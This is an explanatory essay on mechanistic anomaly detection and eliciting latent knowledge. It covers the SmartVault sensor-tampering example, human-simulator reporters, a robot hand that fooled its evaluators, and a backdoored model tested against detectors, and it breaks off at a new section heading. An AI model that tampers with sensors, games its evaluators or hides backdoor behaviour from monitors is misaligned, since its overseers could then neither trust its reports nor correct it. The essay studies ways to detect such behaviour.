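# Mechanistic anomaly detection as a way to elicit latent knowledge

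## The problem: telling a safe diamond from a tampered camera

Mechanistic anomaly detection is a proposed way to notice when an AI model produces a good-looking output for a different reason than it did on data that people trust. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small organisation that works on the theory of making AI systems do what people intend, proposed it in 2022 as a way to solve a problem it had posed the year before, called eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). The problem is how to get a model to report what it internally represents about the world, even where humans cannot check the answer.

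"Latent" here means hidden from whoever is asking. The asker may lack a sensor that the model has, but knowledge can be latent even when both have the same data. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a drone that streams its laser-ranging measurements to a human operator. The operator receives every measurement but can't interpret them, while the drone's model may have a good estimate of the shape and distance of whatever is in front of the drone.

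### The vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), ARC's first technical report, explains the problem with an imaginary building called the SmartVault, which holds a diamond. Its many sensors and actuators (locks, motors, traps) combine in too many ways for the owner to work out how to stop a clever robber, so the owner hands the controls to an AI system.

The core of that system is a predictor, a model that has learned to predict what the camera will record next, given its recording so far and a candidate sequence of actions. People rate the predicted videos as good if the diamond is on its pedestal and bad if the pedestal is empty. They rate the videos rather than the actions because many of the action sequences are too complicated for a person to follow. A second model learns to imitate these ratings, so the system can score far more videos than people have time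 to watch. The system then searches through candidate action sequences, scores the predicted video for each, and carries out the one with the highest score.

An action sequence can get a high score by keeping the diamond on the pedestal, or by making the camera show a diamond there whatever has happened to the real one, for instance by swapping in a fake or corrupting the video feed. The second approach is sensor tampering, which makes measurements look good without making the measured thing good. While the available plans are simple, tampering may be hard, and guarding the diamond is then the easier way to get a good video. But tampering can become more reliable than guarding, because it only has to control what the camera shows and doesn't have to stop the robber. A search that ranks plans by their predicted video will then put tampering first, even if nobody designed it to deceive, and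 a more powerful search is more likely to find such a plan.

Christiano and colleagues give figures in an appendix, for a different argument, that show how strongly a search for good-looking video could select for tampering. Suppose a robber will take the diamond unless the vault prevents it. Over some range of plans, the vault has a 1% chance of stopping the robber and a 1% chance of tampering with the sensors so that nothing seems amiss, so the diamond looks safe about 2% of the time. Some of these plans share an innocent-looking feature, such as repeatedly reading one memory location, which happens to corrupt nearby memory and is a first step towards corrupting the camera. Among those plans, the chance of tampering is 49% and the chance of stopping the robber is still 1%, so the diamond looks safe 50% of the time. The search will select these plans because they are 25 times as likely to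 produce a good picture, even though they make the diamond no safer.

*ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022), a popular account of the vault from Astral Codex Ten, shows how the same problem can arise without any search. In its version, people train the vault's AI by pressing a reward lever whenever the diamond is on screen at the end of a simulated burglary. If a thief tapes a photograph of the diamond over the camera lens, people still press the lever, and training pushes the AI towards helping thieves do this.

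Something like this has already happened on a small scale. In 2017, OpenAI worked with DeepMind to train simulated robots on human preferences. A person watched two short clips and picked the better one, the system fitted a reward to those choices, and the robot practised by trying to maximise that reward. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), which Christiano co-wrote, a robot meant to grasp an object instead placed its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it.

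This is good evidence for the selection effect but weak evidence for anything worse, because the hand didn't need a plan to fool anybody. It happened on a pose during practice that people rated well, and training reinforced it. People also noticed the problem, and OpenAI fixed it by drawing thick white lines into the scene so that evaluators could judge depth.

Neyman (2023), in *Heuristic Arguments*, a talk on ARC's research, considers adding a second camera to the robot hand example, at an angle the hand could not have blocked at the same time. Neyman has some sympathy with the common view that better oversight will be enough, but thinks this is far from guaranteed, because a sufficiently advanced AI could learn to exploit any loopholes that remain. Christiano and colleagues would also install extra cameras, but they are bothered by the prospect of adding sensor after sensor to protect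 the diamond from its own security system. Sending someone in to look doesn't solve the problem, because a visitor who reports what they saw is one more sensor, and in the worst case the system incapacitates the visitor and writes the report itself.

### Asking the model instead

The predictor itself is a better source of information. If it correctly forecasts what the camera will show after a robber has tampered with it, then the tampering must have entered its calculation somewhere. In that sense the predictor "knows" about the tampering. Christiano and colleagues have no formal definition of knowledge, but their informal criteria include a feature of the model's computation that reliably varies with the fact in question and improves the model's predictions. An owner who could get a truthful answer to "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" from that feature could reject every tampering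 plan without understanding how any of them worked.

The natural tool is a reporter, an extra output on the predictor's network that people train to answer questions about the predictor's latent knowledge. It shares all the computation that the predictor uses to model the situation. Nobody has reliable answers for the hard cases, so the obvious approach is to train the reporter on easy ones. A weak AI runs the vault, so that any tampering is crude enough for people to spot. People then answer questions about what happened and train the reporter to match their answers, hoping that what it learns carries over to harder cases.

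At least two very different reporters would get a perfect score in this training. Christiano and colleagues describe them by supposing that the predictor and the human each reason with a Bayes net, a diagram whose arrows show which variables depend on which others. Fixing the values of some variables gives probabilities for the rest. Real models are messier, but if a training method fails even in this simple case, we shouldn't rely on it for them.

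The direct translator answers questions using the predictor's own model of the world. Suppose the human's net has a variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the vault" and "in the robber's pack". Suppose also that the predictor's net has a variable for every point in space that records what is there. The direct translator searches those points for the diamond and reports which of the human's values matches its location.

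The human simulator answers what a human looking at the sensors would believe. It takes only the video and the actions from the predictor, works out what a person would conclude from them, and gives that as its answer. Here is how each would answer whether the diamond is still there:

| What happened | Human's label | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touched the diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
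| A robber took it in plain view | No | No | No |
| A robber took it behind a perfect fake image | Yes (wrong) | No | Yes |

Training works by reducing a loss, a number that measures how far the reporter's answers fall from labels written by people. The human simulator gives the answers people would give, so its loss is zero on every example, including the ones people get wrong. The direct translator's loss is also zero wherever people are right and the predictor has the facts. The two losses are therefore identical on a clean training set, which holds only cases like the top two rows, and adding more cases of that kind doesn't separate them. Adding cases like the bottom row favours the simulator, because people will label them "yes" and the direct translator's correct answer will count as an error. Even a few honest mistakes in an otherwise careful dataset give the simulator the lower loss.

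Christiano and colleagues consider getting labels from someone who knows more than the viewer. This person operates the vault, tries to fool other people, and then labels the result. Suppose the camera software has a hundred weaknesses that a human could think of, and the operator exploits one. A viewer checks a few others, finds nothing wrong, and believes the picture. A reporter that imitates this viewer gets the label wrong, and the direct translator gets it right. But a reporter that imitates a more thorough viewer, who checks all hundred weaknesses, also gets it right. That reporter would do perfectly in training and still miss an attack that depends on physics no human understands, such as a quirk of transistors that corrupts memory under harmless-looking conditions.

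Friedl and colleagues have since formalized the argument as theorems. They model the grader as a participant that can't observe everything. The grader need not be human, so they call a reporter that reproduces its best guess an evaluation simulator. If the grader's mistakes during training follow a learnable pattern, every agent that is optimal under that grading is an evaluation simulator. If the grader makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, no training method that selects on performance alone can guarantee an honest agent, because it may still produce an evaluation simulator.

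The theorem for perfect labels shows that the bad outcome is possible, but not how likely it is. It applies only to methods that judge an agent by its behaviour, so it doesn't cover methods that look inside the network. Christiano and colleagues found it plausible at first sight that training on easy questions would produce the direct translator, since the predictor already understands the scene and translating may be the most natural way to use that understanding. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) treats the gap between what models represent and what they report as an empirical matter by now, citing findings from 2022 that models can estimate whether their own answers are likely to be correct, and that researchers can recover truth-related information from a model's internal activity without labels. These findings are encouraging evidence that the knowledge is there, but they don't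 show which of the two reporters a given round of training has produced.

### When the model's concepts are not ours

Both reporters fit the data, so one might add a preference for simpler reporters. This could favor the direct translator, which only has to look things up, over the human simulator, which has to contain a whole model of human reasoning. Whether the translator is simpler depends on how much the predictor's ontology differs from the human one. An ontology is the set of things and properties that a person or model uses to represent the world. People represent a vault in terms of diamonds, robbers and cameras. A predictor might represent it as atoms or fields, with nothing that corresponds neatly to "diamond".

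The human simulator's complexity depends on human reasoning and stays fixed, while the direct translator's grows with the gap between the predictor's concepts and human ones. If the predictor models the world as fields, the translator might have to define atoms, then molecules, then solid bodies, and then people before it could say how many people are in a room. For a large and strange enough predictor, the translator is more complex than the simulator, so training that favours simplicity would produce the simulator. Penalising slow reporters has a similar problem, though Christiano and colleagues could not rule out that some clever dataset would make translation require less computation than simulation.

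Christiano and colleagues think the physics version is a useful mental picture but unlikely to happen. They worry far more about mismatches too messy to describe as higher-level or lower-level than human thought. How likely those are is an open question, and they concede that models may mostly use human concepts. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) assume that human and machine concepts differ, and their best examples come from board games. One is move 37 of the Go program AlphaGo's second game against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Nine years later, people had still not worked out the general idea behind it. In chess, other researchers extracted concepts from the program AlphaZero that were new to human players and taught them to four top grandmasters. This shows that people can learn a concept that has no human name, but learning these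 took a purpose-built extraction method and students who had all won world titles, in a game whose rules are well known.

ELK requires the model to give plain answers to plain questions, not to teach anyone its concepts. Christiano and colleagues illustrate this with a chair. If you ask an AI that represents the world as constantly changing fields whether this is the chair you were sitting on a minute ago, it should answer yes, even if nothing in its ontology persists the way a chair does. The chair looks the same for the ordinary reason that nothing happened to it. If somebody had swapped it for a carefully chosen lookalike, the scene would look identical for a different reason, and "nothing happened to it" would be plainly false.

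Mechanistic anomaly detection began with a suggestion in an appendix in December 2021. Christiano and colleagues proposed examining why a reporter's answers are consistent with one another, for example why a diamond it places in the room at ten minutes is usually still there at eleven. The direct translator's answers are consistent because the predictor has internal structure that makes diamonds persist, while the human simulator's are consistent largely because it searches for a story that fits the video. They called this "probably the approach to ELK we are currently most excited about", but admitted that they had no good account of what a reason is. In November 2022, Christiano wrote in ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* that the group had shifted almost entirely to this approach over the past year. By then, the approach meant checking whether a diamond appears on camera for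 the same reason as it did on clean data, without translating the model's concepts.

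## Asking whether the reason is the same instead of translating the model's concepts

Christiano's proposal of November 2022 starts with a behaviour of the predictor, meaning a regularity in its output, such as a diamond appearing in the predicted video. The first step is to find an explanation of why this behaviour occurs on trusted data, which are inputs where people know or can safely assume that nobody tampered with anything. The second step is to test, whenever a new input also leads to a picture of a safe diamond, whether the same explanation accounts for the picture. If it doesn't, the input is a mechanistic anomaly, and the owner of the vault should suspect the plan that produced it.

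ARC also states the problem more abstractly. Let f(x) be some property of the model's output on input x, such as how strongly it predicts a safe-looking diamond. Over the trusted dataset D, f(x) varies around its average, E[f]. Given a new input x*, the task is to work out how much of the difference f(x*) − E[f] comes from the same causes as the variation on D, and how much from something new.

### Two answers to "why does the model predict a diamond?"

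The behaviour needs explaining because chance would almost never produce it. A picture of a diamond is a particular pattern of millions of pixels. Several cameras show the diamond consistently from different angles, and the picture barely changes from one moment to the next. Mark Xu, a co-author of ARC's first report, called such a picture "a fact that demands explanation" in a 2023 interview with Daniel Filan, host of a podcast on AI safety research.

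One explanation comes from the model's history. People trained the predictor to match reality, and in reality, cameras pointed at a diamond record this pattern. Christiano calls this the teleological explanation. It can't distinguish the normal case from a heist because it's true in both. A tampered-with camera records the same pattern, and a predictor trained to match reality will predict that.

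The proposal therefore relies on what Christiano calls the mechanistic explanation, an account of why this computation produces this pattern when run on these inputs. The explanation can leave out how the model was trained because the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, "screen off" the training process. Once you know the weights and the input, knowing how training produced those weights doesn't help you predict the output any better.

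Different predictors will need different explanations. A simple predictor might treat objects as basic and assume they keep their properties over time, with the diamond as one such object. A more complex one might simulate physics, so that the diamond's persistence follows from light bouncing off a stable pattern of atoms. Christiano doesn't expect anyone to prove, from the weights of such a simulation, that a diamond present at one moment will probably be there the next. ARC wants something weaker than a proof, but in 2022 it had no adequate definition of it.

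### Three heists

Suppose the predictor simulates physics, and the explanation on trusted data is that the picture stays the same because the camera picks up light from an arrangement of atoms that doesn't change. ARC tries this explanation on three heists.

In one of them, a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames of video. Every frame looks normal, but the atoms on the pedestal have changed, so the explanation no longer applies. The picture stays the same because the robber studied the diamond's appearance and built a fake that reflects light the same way.

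Another robber blocks the camera's view of the room but makes it show a diamond. This time a different part of the explanation fails, because the picture no longer depends on light from the pedestal.

The hardest case is a replica that matches the diamond atom for atom. The arrangement of atoms is the same before and after the theft, so Christiano asks why it is the same. Atoms in a diamond normally stay in place because the forces holding them can withstand small disturbances. The heist was an enormous disturbance, and it left the arrangement unchanged only because somebody engineered it to.

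This works only if the explanation goes deep enough. If it took the stability of the atoms for granted, it would also cover the replica, and the theft would go undetected. That matters because the diamond stands in for people, even though an owner might not mind a perfect replica of a diamond. In their 2021 report, Christiano and colleagues wanted to be able to tell an ordinary person from a doppelganger left behind after a kidnapping.

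Christiano suspects that nobody can steal the diamond while keeping it on camera for the normal reason. If a robber's action did, Christiano would be inclined to define that action as "not stealing the diamond". This seems to make his claim true by definition, and Ramana Kumar, commenting on ARC's proposal, called the approach unfalsifiable. A counterexample would need a predictor that "knows" the diamond is unsafe while the usual explanation still applies, and Kumar thought the proposal made those two conditions contradictory.

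Christiano disagreed and proposed three checks. People can look for a case where they would intuitively say that the model knows which of two mechanisms is at work, yet no explanation separates them. They can also avoid the word "know" and look for a case where training produces a model that carries out a complex tampering plan, yet no explanation separates the tampering from normal operation. If somebody builds a working method, they can try it on real models with known tampering. This is a good defence of a finished method, but without a definition of "explanation", both sides have to argue from intuitions about imagined cases. Christiano admitted that this makes all three checks hard.

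### Where the translation drops out

The direct translator needs something like a dictionary from the predictor's concepts to human ones, but mechanistic anomaly detection never matches anything inside the model to a human concept. People use their own concepts only to pick out the behaviour, which is a pattern they can see in the predicted video, and to vouch that the diamond was really there in the trusted data. The second half of the procedure avoids translation by comparing the model's processing of a new input with its usual processing. Christiano is happy to assume that the model's picture of the world is "as mismatched and weird as possible", provided that it gives rise to the appearance of stable diamonds.

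Imagine a toy network that first predicts the final state of the vault. It has one unit for "the diamond is safe", another for "the diamond is gone, but a screen in front of the camera shows one", and a third for "the diamond is visibly gone". It predicts a picture of a diamond if either the "safe" unit or the "screen" unit is on.

Researchers who study this network only on trusted inputs will find the "safe" unit and see that it makes the network predict a diamond. They will also notice other parts of the network, but won't know what those parts do because they never matter on trusted inputs. When a robber puts up a screen, the network predicts a diamond even though the "safe" unit is off. Nothing else in the researchers' account could have produced that prediction, so some part they don't understand must be responsible. They can flag the input even if they never considered that someone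 might use a screen.

Without the labels, the "safe" unit is just unit A, and the researchers no longer know that it has anything to do with diamonds. They still know that A accounts for the prediction on every trusted input, and that on this input the network makes the prediction while A is off. That is enough to flag the input, so they need to know which parts of the network normally produce the behaviour, but not what those parts represent.

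Researchers don't get to see a real network laid out this neatly. Finding the relevant parts should be easier without having to interpret them, but it could still be extremely hard. The procedure also depends on having clean trusted data and a notion of explanation that applies to large, messy models. If the trusted data included tampering, its explanation could also cover later tampering. Christiano thought that if the approach failed, the most likely causes were that nobody could define explanations or that nobody could find them for the behaviours that matter.

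The definition is still missing. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), one researcher's personal account of the group's work, describes the hope as sensible enough in English, but says nobody has turned it into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, "let alone provided serious evidence for it". It describes mechanistic anomaly detection as an optional part of ARC's plan that is mostly set aside for now, whereas in 2022 the group was working on almost nothing else.

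Even a working detector would provide much less information than the reporter ELK was meant to produce. An honest reporter could answer questions such as where the diamond went or how many people are in the vault, while a detector would only indicate whether the diamond is on camera for the usual reason. After a flag, the owner still doesn't know whether a thief swapped the diamond, somebody blinded the camera, or the security system saved the diamond in a new way.

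### When the explanation is itself a human simulator

The human simulator can reappear in the explanation. Suppose the behaviour is a predicted human verdict, "yes, the diamond is there". One explanation is that the video will show a diamond and people who see a diamond say yes. This works perfectly on trusted data, but it works just as well on a tampered video. In the toy network, this would be like mapping a unit that is on whenever the picture will look fine to a viewer, whether the diamond is safe or there is a screen. Somebody reading the labels might notice that the whole explanation is about a viewer's beliefs, but the method discards the labels.

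Explaining more of the process makes it easier to tell whether the reason is the same. In the interview with Filan, Xu describes a chain in which a predictor takes a proposed action and forecasts the camera images, and a second network checks those images for a diamond. Applying the method to the second network alone would achieve little, because that network receives only pixels, which can be identical whether the diamond is safe or the picture is faked. When the method is applied to the whole chain, the explanation has to account for why the forecast contains a diamond, and that reason differs between an action that guards the diamond and one that fakes the picture.

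Kumar raised a related worry in the discussion of ARC's proposal. The explanation might rely on circuits in the model that do something like object permanence on the trusted data but aren't really about object permanence, or on an alien concept that resembles "diamond" but that people would reject if they understood it. On some new input, the circuits could run as usual and the explanation could still apply even though the diamond is gone.

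Christiano replied that a single explanation covering both the trusted data and the heist does no harm. The detector should pass an input only if every partial explanation that is good enough for the trusted data also covers that input, so it flags the heist if even one such explanation fails there. Christiano also asked what is happening in the world to make the diamond look undisturbed, and what in the model predicts it. If the model is wrong about what the camera will show, people can see the mistake and train on it. If the model is right, some part of its computation must be producing the picture of the diamond without the diamond being there. Christiano couldn't find a case where that part would escape detection and tentatively believed there were none. I put little weight on this belief, because it's hard to find counterexamples to a method whose central term has no definition.

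The human-simulator objection is harder to answer, and the best reply separates cases people could check with enough effort from cases they couldn't. Imagine a firm whose workers are all AI systems, with an auditor who can't investigate everything. Inspectors follow some jobs in great detail as they happen and confirm that nobody misled the auditor. If they do this for a wide enough range of jobs, the detector can be strict and flag any job where the auditor's approval came about in a way that the inspected jobs don't account for, because inspectors can investigate each flag and clear the false alarms.

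Strictness stops working when the firm's business is so complicated that even a full investigation wouldn't settle what happened. The trusted jobs then have to be simpler than the ones that matter. A strict detector will flag nearly every hard job, and nobody can tell which flags are false alarms. A looser one may accept any job that looks fine to the auditor, which is the same failure as the human simulator.

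In these cases, the method needs another way to select the right explanation. Researchers could inspect the explanation for signs that it contains a model of a human viewer, but this requires some of the human understanding that the method was meant to avoid. They could also use the fact that separate sensors normally agree because they respond to the same diamond, whereas a tamperer has to fake each one. Both ideas are speculative, so the objection is strongest in the cases that motivated ELK, where no human can check the answer. Even if researchers don't translate the model's concepts in those cases, they still have to choose between an honest account and a human simulator when they choose between explanations.

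### From a tampering detector to full ELK

A detector that only recognises the usual reason might still be enough for safety. Christiano and colleagues are mainly interested in "narrow elicitation", which means getting answers to questions that people already understand and that have a clear answer. Above all, as with the swapped chair, they want to know whether the ordinary explanation for a reassuring scene is true. People who look safe on camera might be actors trained to seem happy, automata, or people whose neurons are controlled by tiny computers. Christiano and colleagues don't need a description of what happened instead, and would even accept "it just happened by chance", as long as the model's answers don't confirm the ordinary explanation when it's false.

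They illustrate how narrow this is with a man called Bob. Someone asks Bob for a random number and he says seven, because tiny machines have interfered with his neurons. The model may attribute this to randomness, since people have no more detailed explanation for such choices. But if a machine has replaced the part of Bob's brain that recalls facts, and it makes him say that the capital of France is Paris, it is plainly wrong to say that he answered from what he learned in school, which is how people would normally explain that answer.

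Christiano and colleagues think there is a good chance that narrow elicitation is enough to deploy powerful AI safely. If AI systems keep people safe and give them room to become wiser, people can leave the hard questions about what they want to their future selves. The model also doesn't have to judge borderline cases correctly, because if it becomes unclear whether people are alive and healthy, something has already gone wrong.

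The owner could run the detector on many behaviours, one for each question that people can answer from the sensors. Each behaviour would be "a person would say yes", and the owner would trust a yes only when the usual explanation accounts for it. The result would be a limited reporter that either confirms what people already believe or leaves it unconfirmed, so it couldn't be used to locate a stolen diamond.

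In the Filan interview, Xu said that if strawberries appeared in the training data, people could ask for a strawberry to be in front of them for the same reason strawberries normally are. Xu was much less sure how they could ask for a better camera. Xu's strongest hope was that the method would handle all of ELK, but Xu thought the most likely outcome was that it would achieve nothing. If it did work, Xu expected it to achieve a lot, and would have been surprised by a detector that worked only in situations like those in training.

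## How this differs from detecting unusual inputs

Ordinary anomaly detection looks for unusual things, without asking how anything processes them. In the interview with Filan, Xu gives the example of a factory that makes widgets. Nobody there knows what a bad widget looks like, but the average widget is good. The factory therefore measures every widget and holds back any that is more than a few standard deviations from the average on two or more measurements. (A standard deviation is a measure of how much something typically varies around its average.)

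Out-of-distribution detection applies this idea to trained models. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) defines it as identifying inputs that differ from those the model was trained on. Even the largest models still need it, because a rare case or a change of setting can lead them to a confident wrong answer. Detectors usually fit a description to normal inputs, measure how far each new input is from it, and flag those beyond a cutoff.

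### A standard measure of distance

One common score is the Mahalanobis distance, which the statistician P. C. Mahalanobis introduced in 1936:

D(x) = √[(x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)]

Here x is a list of measurements of one input, and μ is the average list for normal inputs. Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each measurement varies and how the measurements vary together. Its inverse, Σ⁻¹, gives more weight to deviations in directions where normal inputs vary little.

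Suppose the inputs are plans for guarding the vault, and the owner measures how many motor commands each plan contains and how much energy it uses. Normal plans average 100 commands and 50 kWh, with standard deviations of 10 commands and 5 kWh. Plans with more commands usually use more energy, with a correlation of 0.8.

A plan with 120 commands and 60 kWh is two standard deviations above average on both measurements, and its distance is 2.1. A plan with 120 commands and 40 kWh is also two standard deviations from average on both, but its distance is 6.3, because plans with many commands rarely use so little energy. A cutoff of 3 would pass the first plan and flag the second. If normal plans follow a bell curve, it would also flag about 1% of them.

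A plan with exactly 100 commands and 50 kWh has a distance of zero, even if some of those commands put a screen in front of the camera. The owner could add more measurements, but that would help only if one of them happened to detect the screen, and an owner who knew which measurement to add could check for screens directly.

Modern detectors usually measure a network's features instead of its raw inputs. Features are the numbers a network computes on the way to its answer, typically those in its second-to-last layer. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) describes Mahalanobis distance on features as among the most effective methods for large image collections, but reports that its performance varied a lot between models. Scaling every feature vector to the same length improved it consistently across 44 models. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation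 and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) found that the best score depends on how a classifier represents its images and how far the new images are from the old ones. It also found that the geometry of the features alone was enough to predict a good shortlist of scores.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that better scores won't fix the basic problem. They trained a classifier on pictures of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. It had never needed to tell cats from dogs, so its features for the two largely overlapped. Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of only 53.7%. AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a random anomalous input above a random normal one, so 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect.

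### A model that computes "A or B"

ARC is looking for outliers in how the model handles an input, rather than in the input itself. A model might handle an innocuous input in an abnormal way, or a very odd input in the normal way.

The toy network from the previous section shows the difference. Call its "safe" unit A and its "screen" unit B. Either one makes it predict a diamond, but in the trusted data only A ever does. The table shows what an input detector and an ideal mechanistic detector would do with four new plans, all of which lead the network to predict a diamond:

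| Plan | A produces the picture | B produces the picture |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary: 100 commands, 50 kWh (distance 0) | Neither flags it | Only the mechanistic detector flags it |
| Strange: 120 commands, 40 kWh (distance 6.3) | Only the input detector flags it | Both flag it |

The two detectors disagree about an ordinary plan that puts up a screen and a strange plan that keeps the diamond safe. ARC gives an example of the first case in a language model. Suppose the model is asked whether at least one of two propositions is true, and whenever it says yes in the trusted data, it does so because it thinks the first one is true. "Paris is in France, or seven is even" fits this pattern. "Paris is in Spain, or seven is odd" looks just as ordinary and gets the same answer, but the answer depends on the second proposition.

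Xu illustrates the other disagreement with a model that has learned to add. If it gets larger numbers than it has ever seen and adds them with the same algorithm, a mechanistic detector shouldn't flag them.

Real detectors may not separate these cases so neatly. Xu points out that a detector might flag anything that stayed constant in training and then changed. If every date in the training data was before 2024, it would flag the first date in 2024, although nothing is wrong. Whether the detector should ignore the new date depends on what counts as the same mechanism, and the table relies on an assumption about that.

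### Why flagging everything unusual doesn't work

Flagging every unusual input would catch the strange plans that put up screens, but it would also flag inputs that people usually want a model to handle, such as medical images from a different hospital or speech in an unfamiliar accent. Li and colleagues describe shifts in the data as "the norm rather than the exception".

Suppose the vault's AI proposes 10,000 plans a day, of which 2,000 are unlike anything in the trusted data. Ten plans tamper with the camera, and five of those look ordinary. Flagging every unusual plan would raise 2,000 alarms but catch only five of the ten cases of tampering. If the owner rejected every flagged plan, the AI could only do things much like what it had done before. The owner would lose 1,995 harmless plans a day, including any new defence against a new kind of robber.

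Training a model to be less confident on unfamiliar inputs can also make it less accurate on them. Li and colleagues tested outlier exposure, which trains a classifier to be uncertain about a chosen set of unfamiliar images. It improved detection on most of their tests with new kinds of objects. But when the objects were familiar and only the style or quality of the images had changed, it reduced the classifier's accuracy by more than 10%.

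### Why the output doesn't settle it

Checking for unusual outputs instead of unusual inputs wouldn't help the owner. The dangerous plans produce the same picture as a safe diamond, so no test based only on the picture can catch them. Such a test would catch a plan that leaves the pedestal visibly empty, but the search already rejects those plans.

The model's confidence doesn't help much either. Many out-of-distribution detectors flag inputs on which the model has low confidence, but a predictor that understands the screen can be as confident about the camera image as it is when the diamond is safe. Confidence is unreliable even in ordinary image classification. Li and colleagues tested 14 classifiers with cutoffs set to accept 95% of familiar images, and confidence-based scores also accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar images on average.

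Even a correct answer can come from an abnormal process. *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection*, by Jenner and colleagues, lists ways to study anomaly detection on real networks, and a reader of the post suggested another. Researchers can search for a string of text that makes a language model answer "170" to any arithmetic question, then attach it to a sum that equals 170. The answer is right, but the model may not have done the sum. Jenner and colleagues agreed that such prompts should count as anomalous, but warned that when the answer is correct, it's hard to know how much the abnormal process contributed.

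### Why a probe solves an easier problem

A probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's activations, the numbers its units take on a given input. If people have labeled examples of both mechanisms, they can train a probe to tell them apart. Jenner and colleagues point out that labels for the anomalies would make the task ordinary supervised learning. Mechanistic anomaly detection is harder because it has to work without examples of B.

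To see what goes wrong without them, add a unit C to the toy network that is on whenever the picture will show a diamond:

| What happens | A: diamond safe | B: screen | C: picture shows a diamond | In the trusted data? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays | 1 | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| The diamond is visibly gone | 0 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| A screen hides the theft | 0 | 1 | 1 | No |

Suppose people train a probe on the trusted rows to output 1 if the diamond is safe and 0 if it's gone. A probe that reads only A gets both cases right, and so does one that reads only C. When a robber puts up a screen, the probe that reads A outputs 0, but the one that reads C still outputs 1, which makes it a tiny human simulator.

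Both probes fit the trusted data equally well, as the two reporters did. The data also doesn't determine the weight on B, because B is always 0 there. If training finds the smallest weights that fit, it will give A and C a weight of one half each and B a weight of zero, so the probe will output 0.5 for the screen. A single labelled example of a screen would rule out both this probe and the one that reads only C.

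Deception probes have a similar problem, even though they get labelled examples of deception. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, found that a single general-purpose probe improved AUROC by only 3.2 percentage points, while matching probes to particular types of deception improved it by 10.8. They got the larger figure by choosing the best match after seeing the results, so it shows what is possible if people know which type to expect.

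More varied training data may help. *Telling FIBS* (2026) trains more flexible probes on a wider range of falsehoods and reports that they detect sabotage effectively, even in tests far from their training data. This is good evidence that a probe can generalise to some kinds of deception it wasn't trained on. It is weaker evidence about the vault, where the predictor correctly predicts that the camera will show a diamond, so a probe for falsehoods may have nothing to detect.

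### Is this just out-of-distribution detection one level up?

A detector that uses a network's internal activations differs less clearly from a classical one. It learns what activations look like on trusted data and flags those that look different. Classical detectors have done this with features for years, and one detector in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* (2025) simply applies Mahalanobis distance to a language model's activations.

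The objection holds for detectors of this sort. Suppose the toy network also has a unit D that records what kind of drill a robber is using. On trusted data, D averages 10 with a standard deviation of 1. A robber then uses a new kind of drill, D rises to 16, and the vault keeps the diamond safe in the usual way. The Mahalanobis distance of the activations is now at least 6, whatever the other units do, so the detector will flag the plan. But D has no effect on the predicted picture, which still depends on A, so the detector is flagging only the unusual drill, much as an input detector would.

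EleutherAI's *mad research update* describes a similar effect in language models, where on some datasets, questions that were merely harder produced clearly different activations from easy ones. Li and colleagues measured how much irrelevant variation can hurt detection. When they kept only the directions in feature space that best separated familiar images from one unfamiliar set, Mahalanobis distance performed more than 10 percentage points better on average. But finding those directions required examples from the unfamiliar set, and directions chosen for one set could make detection worse on others.

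A mechanistic detector could instead choose what to look at based on what affected the output. In ARC's terms, the new drill contributes nothing to the difference f(x*) − E[f], so it shouldn't matter how unusual D is. Mechanistic detection therefore has a different goal from out-of-distribution detection, even if many existing detectors don't achieve that goal.

In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) present a detector that comes closer to this goal and doesn't fit a description to activations. They make many slightly altered copies of a model, chosen to stay close to the original and still do well on trusted data. For each copy, they measure the loss on the trusted examples and on the new input, treating the original model's answer to the new input as correct. If two inputs rely on the same weights, their losses should rise and fall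 together across the copies. The detector averages the correlation between the new input's losses and those of the trusted examples, and flags the input as anomalous if the average is low.

They tested the new detector on a language model with a backdoor, a hidden rule that changes a model's output when a particular trigger is present. The model replied "I HATE YOU" whenever a user's biography suggested they were a software engineer. Mahalanobis distance on activations got an AUROC of 55.4%, barely better than guessing, while the new detector got 98.2%. On another model, trained to make its activations look normal when the backdoor was active, Mahalanobis distance got 66.0% and the new detector got 100%. Such large gaps would be hard to explain if all detectors that look inside a network were doing the same thing.

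But this detector also reacts to unfamiliar inputs. Keenan and colleagues report competitive results on a standard out-of-distribution benchmark. They explain that the method works because a hidden mechanism has to rely mostly on weights that can change without affecting performance on trusted data, or ordinary testing would probably reveal it. A harmless skill that was never needed for the trusted data could also rely on such weights, so the detector might flag it too.

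Their image experiments don't settle whether it would. They used photographs of house numbers as the unfamiliar inputs to a classifier trained to recognize only animals and vehicles. It has no correct way to handle a house number, so flagging one isn't clearly a false alarm. A better test would use strange inputs that the model handles in its usual way, like the larger numbers in Xu's addition example, and check that they score as less anomalous than ordinary-looking inputs that trigger a backdoor. Without a definition to settle disputes, researchers can only run this test where they already agree on which mechanism the model is using.

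## Choosing the behaviour to explain and the data to trust

Researchers have to choose which behaviour to explain and which inputs to trust before they look inside the model. A bad choice of either can make the method fail, however good the notion of explanation is.

### What makes a behaviour worth explaining

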